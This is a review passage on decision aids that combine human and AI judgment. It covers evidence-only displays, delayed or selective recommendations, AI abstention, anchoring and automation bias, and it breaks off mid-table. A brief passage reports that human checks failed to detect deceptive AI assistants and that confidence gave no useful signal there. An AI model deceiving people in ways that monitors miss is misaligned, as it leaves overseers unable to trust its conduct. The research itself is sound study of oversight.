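An expert system's answer may not break down into evidence a person can weigh, and this objection may matter more as AI improves. A doctor can consider an irregular border, but an image classifier works from thousands of pixels, and a separate weight for each would be useless. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose grouping inputs, for example into regions of an image or sets of related symptoms, and ruling out hypotheses in stages. A doctor might first see why the evidence favours viral over bacterial diseases, and then why it favours one virus over another. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool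 that combines weight of evidence with concepts people can recognise in an image, and applies it to skin cancer.

These methods make the evidence readable, but a list of familiar concepts can leave out patterns that the AI uses and nobody has named. Grouping by region avoids this because the weights can still add up to the AI's full answer, but it shows the dermatologist only that a patch of skin counts strongly towards melanoma, not why. Even with a familiar feature, a dermatologist can check that the border is irregular but can't tell from the image whether the right ratio is 6 or 2. Changing the ratio from 6 to 2 lowers the probability of melanoma from 43% to 20%, so the dermatologist still has to decide how far to trust the AI.

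## The case for delaying the recommendation or showing it only sometimes

An aid that shows only evidence leaves out the AI's own weighing of that evidence. Delaying the recommendation or showing it only sometimes is a compromise that keeps the recommendation but limits when people see it.

### From diagnostic time-outs to AI aids

Cognitive forcing began in emergency medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the physician Pat Croskerry argued that thinking errors cause most wrong diagnoses in emergency departments, and that doctors could prevent many of these errors through metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking.

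A diagnostic time-out is a simple example. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* considers a patient who takes asthma medicine and doesn't get better. In a time-out, the doctor asks whether the patient has asthma at all before taking the obvious next step of adding another drug. The failed treatment triggers the pause because doctors are most exposed to bias when they think they have settled the diagnosis, and a general warning about bias does little good then.

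The theory behind this divides thinking into two kinds. *Diagnostic Errors* describes System 1 as fast, intuitive and based on recognising patterns, and System 2 as slow, analytical and effortful. A common view in medicine is that most diagnostic errors start in System 1 and that System 2 can correct them. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* explains that metacognition can activate System 2. An AI recommendation is quick to read and usually plausible, so a busy person can accept it using System 1 alone. A forcing step is meant to interrupt this quick acceptance.

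AI aids that delay a recommendation usually require the person to record an answer first, wait a set time, or click a button to ask for it. Answering first leaves a record of the person's independent judgment, which a hospital can compare with the AI's. A 30-second wait gives a radiologist time to think but doesn't ensure that they use it. A button saves time on easy cases, but the people who most need a second opinion may not realise that they need one.

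The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained to spot biases made fewer errors on written cases about bipolar disorder in children. In another study, training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors on computer-based cases. Participants in both studies learned a habit and had to apply it on their own. Software can enforce a step by locking the recommendation until the user completes it, so an AI aid might do better than training, or at least fail for different reasons.

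Slow thinking also can't supply missing knowledge. A dermatologist who has never learned what an early melanoma looks like won't recognise one after a pause, though *Diagnostic Errors* notes a dispute over how much knowledge gaps contribute to wrong diagnoses. In a 2022 blog post on forcing in AI advice, online misinformation and computer security, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues that interruptions help people who are acting without thinking, but that the harder problems probably involve people who reason carefully from mistaken beliefs. Hullman suggests using a plain interruption as a baseline, so that researchers don't credit a new explanation with an improvement that came from making people stop.

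### Why an independent judgment is worth having

The statistical argument for delay is that someone much less accurate than an AI can still improve on its answers, as long as the two make different mistakes. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of fast and slow thinking.

Suppose an AI and a radiologist each estimate the width of a tumour, and neither is too high or too low on average. The AI's errors have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre and the radiologist's 2. A hospital averages the estimates, giving the radiologist's a weight of *w* and the AI's a weight of 1 − *w*. The most accurate average has

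*w* = (σ<sub>A</sub>² − ρσ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>P</sub>) / (σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>P</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>P</sub>)

Here σ<sub>A</sub> and σ<sub>P</sub> are the standard deviations of the AI's and the person's errors, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, *w* is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The variance of the average's error is then 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, which is 20% less than the AI's variance of 1. If the correlation is 0.5, the numerator becomes 1 − 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 0, so *w* is 0 and the hospital does best to ignore the radiologist.

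| Correlation between errors | Person's best weight | Error variance of the best average | Reduction from the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |

Seeing the AI's estimate first can make a radiologist's errors correlate with the AI's. Suppose the errors would have been uncorrelated, but the radiologist moves halfway towards the AI's estimate before recording an answer. That answer now contains half of the AI's error, and the correlation rises from 0 to about 0.45.

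A hospital could undo the pull if it knew how large it was. If the AI's estimate is 16 millimetres and the radiologist reports 20 after moving halfway towards it, the radiologist's independent estimate was 24, and the hospital can average 24 with 16 as before. But if the radiologist moved only a quarter of the way, the independent estimate was about 21. People differ in how far they move, and the same person may move further on some cases than on others, so in practice the hospital would be guessing the independent estimate.

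Even without a correction, this kind of pull toward the AI's figure does limited harm. If the hospital gives the radiologist's reported figure the usual weight of 0.2, the weighted average still has 15% less error variance than the AI alone. A radiologist who moves exactly four-fifths of the way to the AI's figure has already made the best possible average, so the reported figure needs no correction.

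The loss is permanent if the radiologist copies the AI's figure, or if the figure changes where the radiologist looks. A radiologist who sees "clear" and stops searching may miss a shadow in the corner, and no formula can recover it afterward. Answering before seeing the AI's figure prevents this, at least for the initial reading, but it can't remove the correlation that comes from the radiologist and the AI studying the same image. To address that correlation, Alex Moehring, one of the economists behind the radiology experiment, suggests in an interview with MIT IDE that developers train AI on information people aren't already using.

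Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured several of these quantities in an online fact-checking experiment. Among statements with the same true answer, the correlation between people's unaided assessments and the AI's was only 0.13 to 0.20, so people had a good deal to add. When they saw the AI's assessment first, they spent about four seconds less on each statement, from a base of 48 seconds. The researchers estimate that this barely changed the quality of people's own information overall, but that it fell by 2.7 percentage points where the AI was confident that a statement was false. That loss fits the argument, though it is fairly small.

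### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

Selective advice needs a rule for when to show a recommendation. *The Value of AI Advice* bases the rule on how a particular person is likely to respond. Simpler rules use only the AI's confidence. The AI might decide the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to people, with or without its help. Where people must make every decision, it might recommend an answer when confident and otherwise show nothing or offer a few candidates.

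The fact-checking experiment compared several such policies. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the adjusted probability. They did worse than the AI alone when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, because they didn't follow it closely enough. When the probability was 50%, and the AI alone would do no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time.

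Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design policies and tested them on 2,000 new people. The figures below combine the AI's decisions with people's.

| Policy | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide and always see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide and see one of three broad levels of probability | 72.5% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
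| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without it | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people see its probability for the rest | 74.9% |

Dividing the work between people and the AI was better than having either do all of it. Once the AI had handled the cases where its predictions were confident, showing people its probability for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Uncertain predictions had little effect on people's performance here, whereas in the radiology experiment they made doctors perform worse.

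These results give less support to hiding the AI's probability when a person must make every decision. Doing so lowered performance by about 3.5 points, and the researchers found no range of probabilities that would be worth hiding. This may not hold everywhere. The researchers cite a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which people were more accurate with a less precise AI because they put in more effort.

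In this experiment, people held back from following the AI when it was confident mostly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, weighed their own readings about right but gave the AI too little weight. A forcing step that makes people think for themselves might not suit either group.

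Dividing the work also helps less as AI improves. The researchers estimated the effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, the model classified 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. Accuracy would rise to 86.7% if people handled the 13.9% of statements on which they should still do better than the AI, but would fall to 83.0% if people decided every case after seeing the AI's probability. These estimates assume that people would treat the new model's probabilities as they treated the old one's. Some of the remaining errors also aren't real, since 12 of the 20 that the researchers checked had a wrong or ambiguous official answer.

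All of these policies depend on the AI being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Xu and colleagues found that, on a mixed set of questions, GPT-5-mini was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time. On three tests of spotting deception by AI assistants, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance, so showing only the confident recommendations would have been useless there. The approach seems better suited to fact-checking. In the experiment reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the AI alone was 87.7% accurate, people alone were 80.6% accurate, and combining their judgments gave 89.3%.

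### Offering two candidates

When an AI is unsure, a short list of possible answers gives the person more information than no recommendation and is less definite than a single one. Xu and colleagues showed participants GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers. Participants adopted a suggestion in 77% of cases when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad. But they still followed the model more often than not when it was wrong, on the questions where the researchers most wanted a human check. In these cases, participants who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for those who rejected it.

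Showing a second candidate answer did little to make participants consider alternatives. They seem to have anchored on the answer at the top. On some of the reasoning and science questions they got wrong even though the right answer was on the screen, the right answer was often listed second. Shuffling the order would at least stop the list from revealing which answer the model ranked first.

The suggestions worked best when they made checking easier. Someone who has missed a detail in a long passage can find it quickly once they know what to look for. The suggestions worked badly on tedious logic puzzles, where solving the puzzle took more effort than accepting an answer, and on matters of taste, such as judging a cartoon caption.

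The same researchers also tried dividing each question between the model and people. The model broke the question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to people. People's final accuracy was 26.3%, slightly below the 28.4% they reached unaided. On the deception tests, the smaller questions were about the surface topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and none were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. People who answer only the questions an AI selects can't easily correct its selection.

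### When the AI abstains

One reason for an AI to abstain, or give no recommendation, is that even good advice takes effort to consider. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study in which radiologists in two of three hospital departments stopped using an AI's results because reconciling them with their own readings was too demanding.

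To see how people respond to abstention itself, Wolczynski and colleagues ran a judge-advisor experiment in which 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones. For roughly half the participants, the AI gave no recommendation on two decisions in the middle of the session, while the others got a recommendation every time. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

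Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, abstention raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the other 340, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be chance. The evidence that the two groups responded differently is stronger than the evidence for either change alone. People's ratings of their own skill predicted their response to abstention, but how well they chose before seeing advice did not.

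The self-rated experts seem to have been tired of advice. Before the AI first abstained, experts whose first answer was wrong accepted its correction at similar rates in both conditions. Afterwards, acceptance fell to 41.4% among those who always got advice but stayed higher, at 67.2%, among those who had seen the AI abstain. These comparisons rest on only 182 decisions. Experts in the abstention group also reported about 20% less mental burden, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 points of the 15-point rise.

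The AI never gave bad advice in this experiment, and it abstained at random. This separates people's reaction to abstention from the effect of better advice. But the experiment can't show whether abstention would have made the experts more willing to accept wrong recommendations, which is the risk of using it to make advice more persuasive.

### What people infer from silence

When an AI shows nothing, a doctor should sometimes be reassured and sometimes be more worried, depending on the rule for when it shows something. Suppose 2 of every 100 women whose scans a radiologist calls clear have cancer, and an AI raises an alert for one of those two and no one else. If no alert appears, the chance of cancer falls from 2% to about 1%. Now suppose that 20 of 100 patients with a suspicious lump have cancer, and the AI gives a recommendation only when it is confident. It is confident about 80 patients,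 10 of whom have cancer. The other 10 cancers are among the remaining 20 patients, so if no recommendation appears, the chance of cancer rises from 20% to 50%.

People can correctly interpret the absence of an AI recommendation only if they know the rule for withholding it. Agarwal and colleagues consider a policy in which the AI marks a statement as true if it gives it more than a 58% probability of being true, and passes the rest to people without showing that probability. The statements that reach people are therefore less likely to be true than usual. The researchers predict that people who take this into account would judge 65.3% of these statements correctly, compared with 61.2% for people who judge as they did before.

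Participants in the financial experiment were told that the AI would offer advice when its input was likely to help. When it withheld advice, the screen showed only "No advice available." Participants could reasonably have concluded that their first choice was fine or that the decision was a close call, but both conclusions would have been unfounded because the AI withheld advice at random. They don't appear to have concluded that the remaining advice was better, since withholding some advice did not measurably raise the experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations.

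A designer can add a message explaining why the recommendation is hidden, such as "the AI is unsure" or "the AI agrees with you". The second message reveals the recommendation. The first reveals less, but a doctor who knows that the AI usually recognises harmless lumps with confidence will still read it as a warning.

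## Does seeing a recommendation distort judgment?

Advocates of evidence-only aids and of delayed recommendations both assume that people's judgment gets worse after they see the AI's answer. A change of mind doesn't prove this, because moving towards good advice is sensible. Researchers therefore look for behaviour that sensible use of information can't easily explain, such as following an adviser with a known bad record, ignoring contrary data, or growing more confident without growing more accurate.

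Anchoring is easiest to detect with a number that carries no information. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, asked 289 people for estimates such as the length of the Nile or the top speed of a penguin. Each person also saw a number that was clearly too high or too low, either before or after some background information. The number influenced estimates more when it came first. The distance between people's estimates and the number was then 51% of the distance between the true value and the number, compared with 68% when the number came after the background. The paper gives this difference as 0.52 standard deviations, but its own averages imply about 0.8, so the result needs repeating. An AI recommendation usually carries information, which makes any excess influence harder to measure.

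### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

One solution is to use an AI that is nearly always wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model would make up its answers.

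In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In the third experiment, with no money at stake, access to the AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of questions answered correctly fell from 28% to 10%.

The last experiment is the closest to showing a recommendation immediately, because the AI's answer appeared automatically. Some participants also gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Subtracting the other two columns from the total gives the wrong answers below.

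| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI's answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI's answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

The AI led people to make mistakes even on questions they could have answered correctly on their own. With no money at stake, seeing its answers raised the share of wrong answers by 54 percentage points. About 34 of those points came from questions that people would otherwise have declined, and 20 from questions they would otherwise have got right. Putting money at stake doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the AI's answers, but they still declined far less often than people without the AI. Under the payment rule, they lost an average of 6.5 cents per question, compared with 0.7 cents for people without the AI.

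Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the AI was almost always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has found AI right on most factual questions has a reason to trust it about films. A confidence of 76 is about what they might report if they expected the AI to be right three times out of four. Some leading models often answered these questions correctly, except for the hardest one. So the experiments show what happens when an AI fails and people aren't warned, but not how often that happens.

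The effect of money is harder to explain as reasonable trust in the AI. The AI's answers were equally unreliable in both conditions, yet a 10-cent stake led people to reject more of them and get more questions right. Without the AI, the stake didn't affect accuracy. Some participants probably had a better answer in mind but went with the AI's unless money was at stake. Others may have looked the answer up, but the researchers didn't record whether they did.

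### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning about the problem. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person hands over one step and keeps control of the rest.

Researchers tested whether seeing a recommendation distorts judgment by using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

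In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access to it raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half its answers were wrong. Confidence didn't measurably fall among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

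The 80% figure overstates how far the AI changed people's answers. Participants without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so many of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake anyway. Final accuracy is a better measure. It was 46% without the chatbot, rose 25 points to 71% when the chatbot was set to be right, and fell 14 points to 32% when it was set to be wrong. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender isn't always irrational, since deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy.

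Their third experiment tested whether people could become more selective. Half the participants earned a bonus for each right answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants, and followed slightly more of its right ones. They had become better at telling good advice from bad. Because the bonus and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

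### Can people learn that the AI is wrong?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback separately. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 reasoning questions, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an AI. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to use false information. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

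In the fifth conversation, the AI always argued against the student's own answer, on a question where the student had felt unsure. Of the students for whom the AI had been right in all four earlier conversations, 95% switched to its answer, compared with 61% of those for whom it had been wrong all four times. The researchers estimate that about 40% of students would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were, so a bad record removed much but not all of the AI's influence.

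This is close to following advice that people know is unreliable. The students whose AI had always been wrong rated it as often incorrect, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale. With only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the other answer. The students may have judged the AI's argument on its merits, but doing so didn't help them much. Across all groups, accuracy on the last question went from 51% to 47%, while average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

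Without feedback, the AI's accuracy made no clear difference to how often students followed it. Jones and colleagues report that, in this condition, students followed a consistently wrong AI 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time. With feedback, they followed the wrong AI 21% of the time and the right one 67%. Students whose AI kept arguing for wrong answers apparently couldn't tell from the conversations alone that it was wrong.

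Feedback works less well when no single case can prove the AI wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which 223 physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients for an imaginary disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, but they implied whom to treat without explicitly recommending it.

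In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whether or not the AI had labelled them "highly sensitive". The doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both groups. Their average rating was too high for the "highly sensitive" patients, at 69.5, and about right for the others, at 51. For every 30 patients in each group, about ten more of the others went untreated, so about five fewer recovered.

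In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and gave the drug average ratings of 68 and 47, when the correct rating was zero.

The doctors also saw less evidence against the labels because they acted on them. A doctor who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves only about three untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. But the doctors could still have noticed that treated patients recovered equally often in both groups.

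The experiments don't show that the AI itself caused the pattern, because no doctors saw labels from another source or worked without labels. An earlier study by Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among members of the public. People also tend to credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, which could explain much of the faith in a useless drug.

Vinas and colleagues also offer a more charitable reading. Doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody told these doctors that the system was untested. A doctor who assumed that the labels came from thousands of earlier cases could reasonably give the labels more weight than 60 new cases. In a real clinic, doctors would also know something about the disease and the patient, which might make a bad label easier to spot.

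### Experts and time pressure

Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead experts doing familiar work. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found that such suggestions misled mammogram readers at every level of experience. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking for oneself.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing an AI's estimates distorted the judgment of 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with the AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

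The experts moved about halfway to the AI's figure. In a statistical model of their second estimates, their first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure had 0.44. These weights were 0.57 and 0.41 without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

Giving an adviser nearly half the weight is about right when it is as accurate as the expert and its errors are unrelated to the expert's, though Rosbach and colleagues treat this pull as anchoring. The experts' average error also fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The experts relied on the AI less when its figures were poor, though they didn't ignore them.

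The evidence of harm comes from readings that crossed a clinical threshold. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of 25% can lead to a misleading result. In 38 of 560 readings with the AI, or about 7%, an expert moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side when the AI's estimate was also on the wrong side. In 29 readings, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right side when the AI's estimate was correct. The AI seems to have given no overall benefit for this decision, even though it made the average estimate more accurate.

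Time pressure made harmful reversals worse but not more common. The final estimates after these reversals were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it. The samples are small, and no group re-estimated the percentages without the AI, so some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency and some of the overall improvement may come from practice.

### The opposite error

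Other research finds that people use advice too little. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, when 50% would usually have been reasonable. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight, and people checking facts lost accuracy by not following the AI closely enough when its confidence was high.

People may discount AI advice less than human advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.45 for advice from algorithms, and 0.54 among family doctors who used an AI to assess cancer risk. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time, while human advisers did so 65% of the time. However, the forecasters described earlier gave a personal AI slightly less weight than a human expert. Researchers call the first tendency "algorithm appreciation"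 and the second "algorithm aversion", and neither seems to hold in general.

Some of the conflict comes from how researchers measure advice-taking. Studies that find people discount advice usually ask for a numerical estimate first, which gives people a position to defend and lets them compromise between their number and the advice. Participants in the film and puzzle experiments hadn't recorded an answer first, and they couldn't compromise between two film details.

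Whether discounting advice is a mistake depends on the adviser. The table shows the error variance of the combined estimate for a person whose errors have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to the AI's. It uses the earlier calculation for averaging two estimates, with three weights on the AI's advice: the best weight, the 0.3 that people typically give it, and 0.5.

| AI's typical error | Best weight | Variance at best weight | Variance at 0.3 | Variance at 0.5 |
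|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the person's | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Same as the person's | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Twice the person's | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.25 |

In every row, giving the advice a weight of 0.3 leaves the person better off than having no advice, though it is never the best weight. An even split does better with a good adviser but makes the person worse off with a bad one. Discounting advice is therefore a reasonable precaution for someone who can't tell how good an adviser is. When the AI is much more accurate than the person, however, discounting its advice forgoes most of the available improvement.

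### When each error dominates

Shaw and Nave's results allow another break-even calculation, this time of how accurate an AI must be before access to it helps.

| Condition | Accuracy without AI | When AI is right | When AI is wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
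| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

These figures assume that people would respond to an AI's recommendations in the same way however accurate it was. They also come from puzzles on which many people make the AI's mistake unaided, so the break-even point would probably be higher where people rarely make that mistake. Even so, with the overreliance seen in these experiments, showing recommendations would do more harm than good only if the AI were much less accurate than current models are on most questions. With a highly accurate AI, people would probably lose more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones.

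In the last row, the bonus and feedback made people better at rejecting wrong advice but improved their unaided reasoning even more. People then had more accuracy to lose, so the loss from a wrong AI answer grew from about 12 points to 19. Experts likewise have more to lose, but they also know more, which helps them catch the AI's mistakes. In the pathology study, more experienced participants relied less on the AI, which is useful only if they disregard it when it is wrong.

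Time pressure makes good advice more helpful and bad advice more harmful. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit cut unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under the limit, people who used the chatbot regularly still got 71% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was right, but only 12% when it was wrong. They didn't follow wrong answers more often under pressure, whereas the pathologists moved further towards the AI's advice. In both experiments, people in a hurry were less able to correct a bad answer.

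Overreliance is most likely to persist where people rarely find out that the AI was wrong. The students in Jones and colleagues' study could adjust because they saw the correct answer within minutes, while the physicians had to compare recovery rates across dozens of patients. A person who asks an AI whether to forgive a friend may never know for sure whether the advice was good. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI advice sways people's moral judgments even when the advice is inconsistent, and that people may accept it despite reservations about the system.

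## Do people decide better from evidence alone?

An evidence-only aid should prevent some overreliance, because people can't copy an answer they never see. But it also withholds correct answers, and people may misread the evidence or skip it. Researchers began comparing evidence-only aids with recommendations in cockpits and control rooms, long before modern AI.

### Status displays and command displays

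Engineers distinguish a status display, which describes the situation, from a command display, which shows the operator what to do. Crocoll and Coury compared status information with recommendations in 1990.

A 2001 experiment made the comparison for aircraft icing. In a flight simulator, 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the icing was a familiar kind, when the icing began and whether the pilots used the autopilot.

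Either display helped pilots handle the ice when its information was accurate. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing. The researchers concluded that a status display may be the better choice for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. However, the status display also did harm when it was wrong, since an aid that misreads the ice gives the pilot false evidence even without a command.

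A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 such experiments. It ranked systems by how much of the work the machine did, then correlated that ranking with people's performance. The correlation would be 1 if every step towards automation improved performance and −1 if every step worsened it. The average was +0.51 while the machine worked properly and −0.34 after it broke down and people had to take over.

Six of the experiments, including the icing experiment and Crocoll and Coury's, covered both analysing information and selecting an action. The correlations were stronger in those six, at +0.68 and −0.90. The researchers therefore advised keeping people involved in choosing the action wherever a breakdown would be serious.

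The −0.90 is weaker support for evidence-only aids than it looks. It seems to come from only two of the six experiments, because the other four have no figures for performance after a breakdown. A breakdown also differs from bad advice, because a pilot knows an aid has failed when it goes blank but can't tell a wrong command from a right one by looking at it.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more broadly that experiments are a good basis for predicting how people will perform in complex systems, which they think are essentially unpredictable. Most of the 18 experiments also used students. The icing result fits the case for evidence-only aids but doesn't establish a general rule.

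### Hiding the AI's answer

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn from an AI's explanation when they have to work out the answer themselves. Participants chose which of two meals had more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on a fact about food, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions, one to measure what people already knew, one with help, and one to test what they had learned.

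In the first experiment, 251 people saw a simulated AI's recommendation with a one-line explanation. In a later experiment, 221 people saw only the explanation. For example, they might read that avocados are high in fat and then have to notice which meal contained avocado. For other facts, the same people got no help and were told only whether they had answered correctly.

The table gives the average improvement as a share of the possible improvement. For example, a person who goes from 50% right to 70% right has made 40% of the possible improvement.

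| What the AI showed | Improvement with AI help | Improvement without it | Later improvement on facts seen with AI help | Later improvement on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 34% | 17% | 21% | 19% |
| Explanation only | 42% | 16% | 34% | 14% |

Both displays improved people's choices, but only the explanation by itself led to measurable learning. Repeating the experiment with new participants gave the same pattern. Gajos and Mamykina infer that people who saw the answer didn't need to think about the reason for it. They didn't measure thinking directly, and they measured learning within a session that typically lasted minutes.

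The experiments can't show which display leads to better decisions. The AI was always right, so nobody could accept a wrong recommendation. The 42% and the 34% also come from different groups, one mostly paid workers and the other mostly unpaid volunteers. The arrows on the screen differed too, pointing to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended meal otherwise.

Le and colleagues set a much harder test by making their AI wrong on half the questions. They asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age and location. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the weights of evidence for it. A second group saw those weights but not which price band they referred to. The third used the evaluative aid, which showed the evidence for and against all three bands but gave no recommendation.

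The last column of the table is the Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better.

| What people saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | Chose another answer when the AI was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.290 |
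| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 54% | 41% | 0.295 |
| Evidence on all three answers | 53% | 24% | 0.267 |

Hiding the answer reduced overreliance by about 20 percentage points, but underreliance rose by slightly more and the Brier score didn't improve. Showing evidence on the other two answers then reversed most of that increase without raising overreliance. This supports Miller's argument that people need to compare options more than it supports the idea that hiding the recommendation is enough.

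No group saw both a recommendation and the evidence on all three answers, so it is unclear whether the third group did better because the recommendation was hidden or because they had more evidence. There was no unaided group either, so the AI may have hindered people in all three versions. The gain was also small, and even the best group would have scored better, at 0.25, by claiming 50% confidence in every answer.

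Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their choices in writing. Those with evidence on every answer referred to it more than the other groups did. People who saw weights without knowing which price band the weights supported mostly ignored them and relied on the features of the house. That makes sense, because it is hard to use a weight as evidence without knowing which answer it supports.

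### A test that found no benefit

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) included both of the missing groups. Its 375 participants in Germany read 20 facts about each of four real people, such as age, education and whether they worked part-time. They then estimated the chance that each person earned more than the median income, and could receive a bonus of up to £6. The AI was a simple statistical model that classified 15 of 20 such people correctly.

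Two of the five groups saw only evidence. One group had it on the screen from the start. The other, which used the evaluative version, had one button to show the evidence for a high income and another to show the evidence against it.

| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 0.200 | 41 |
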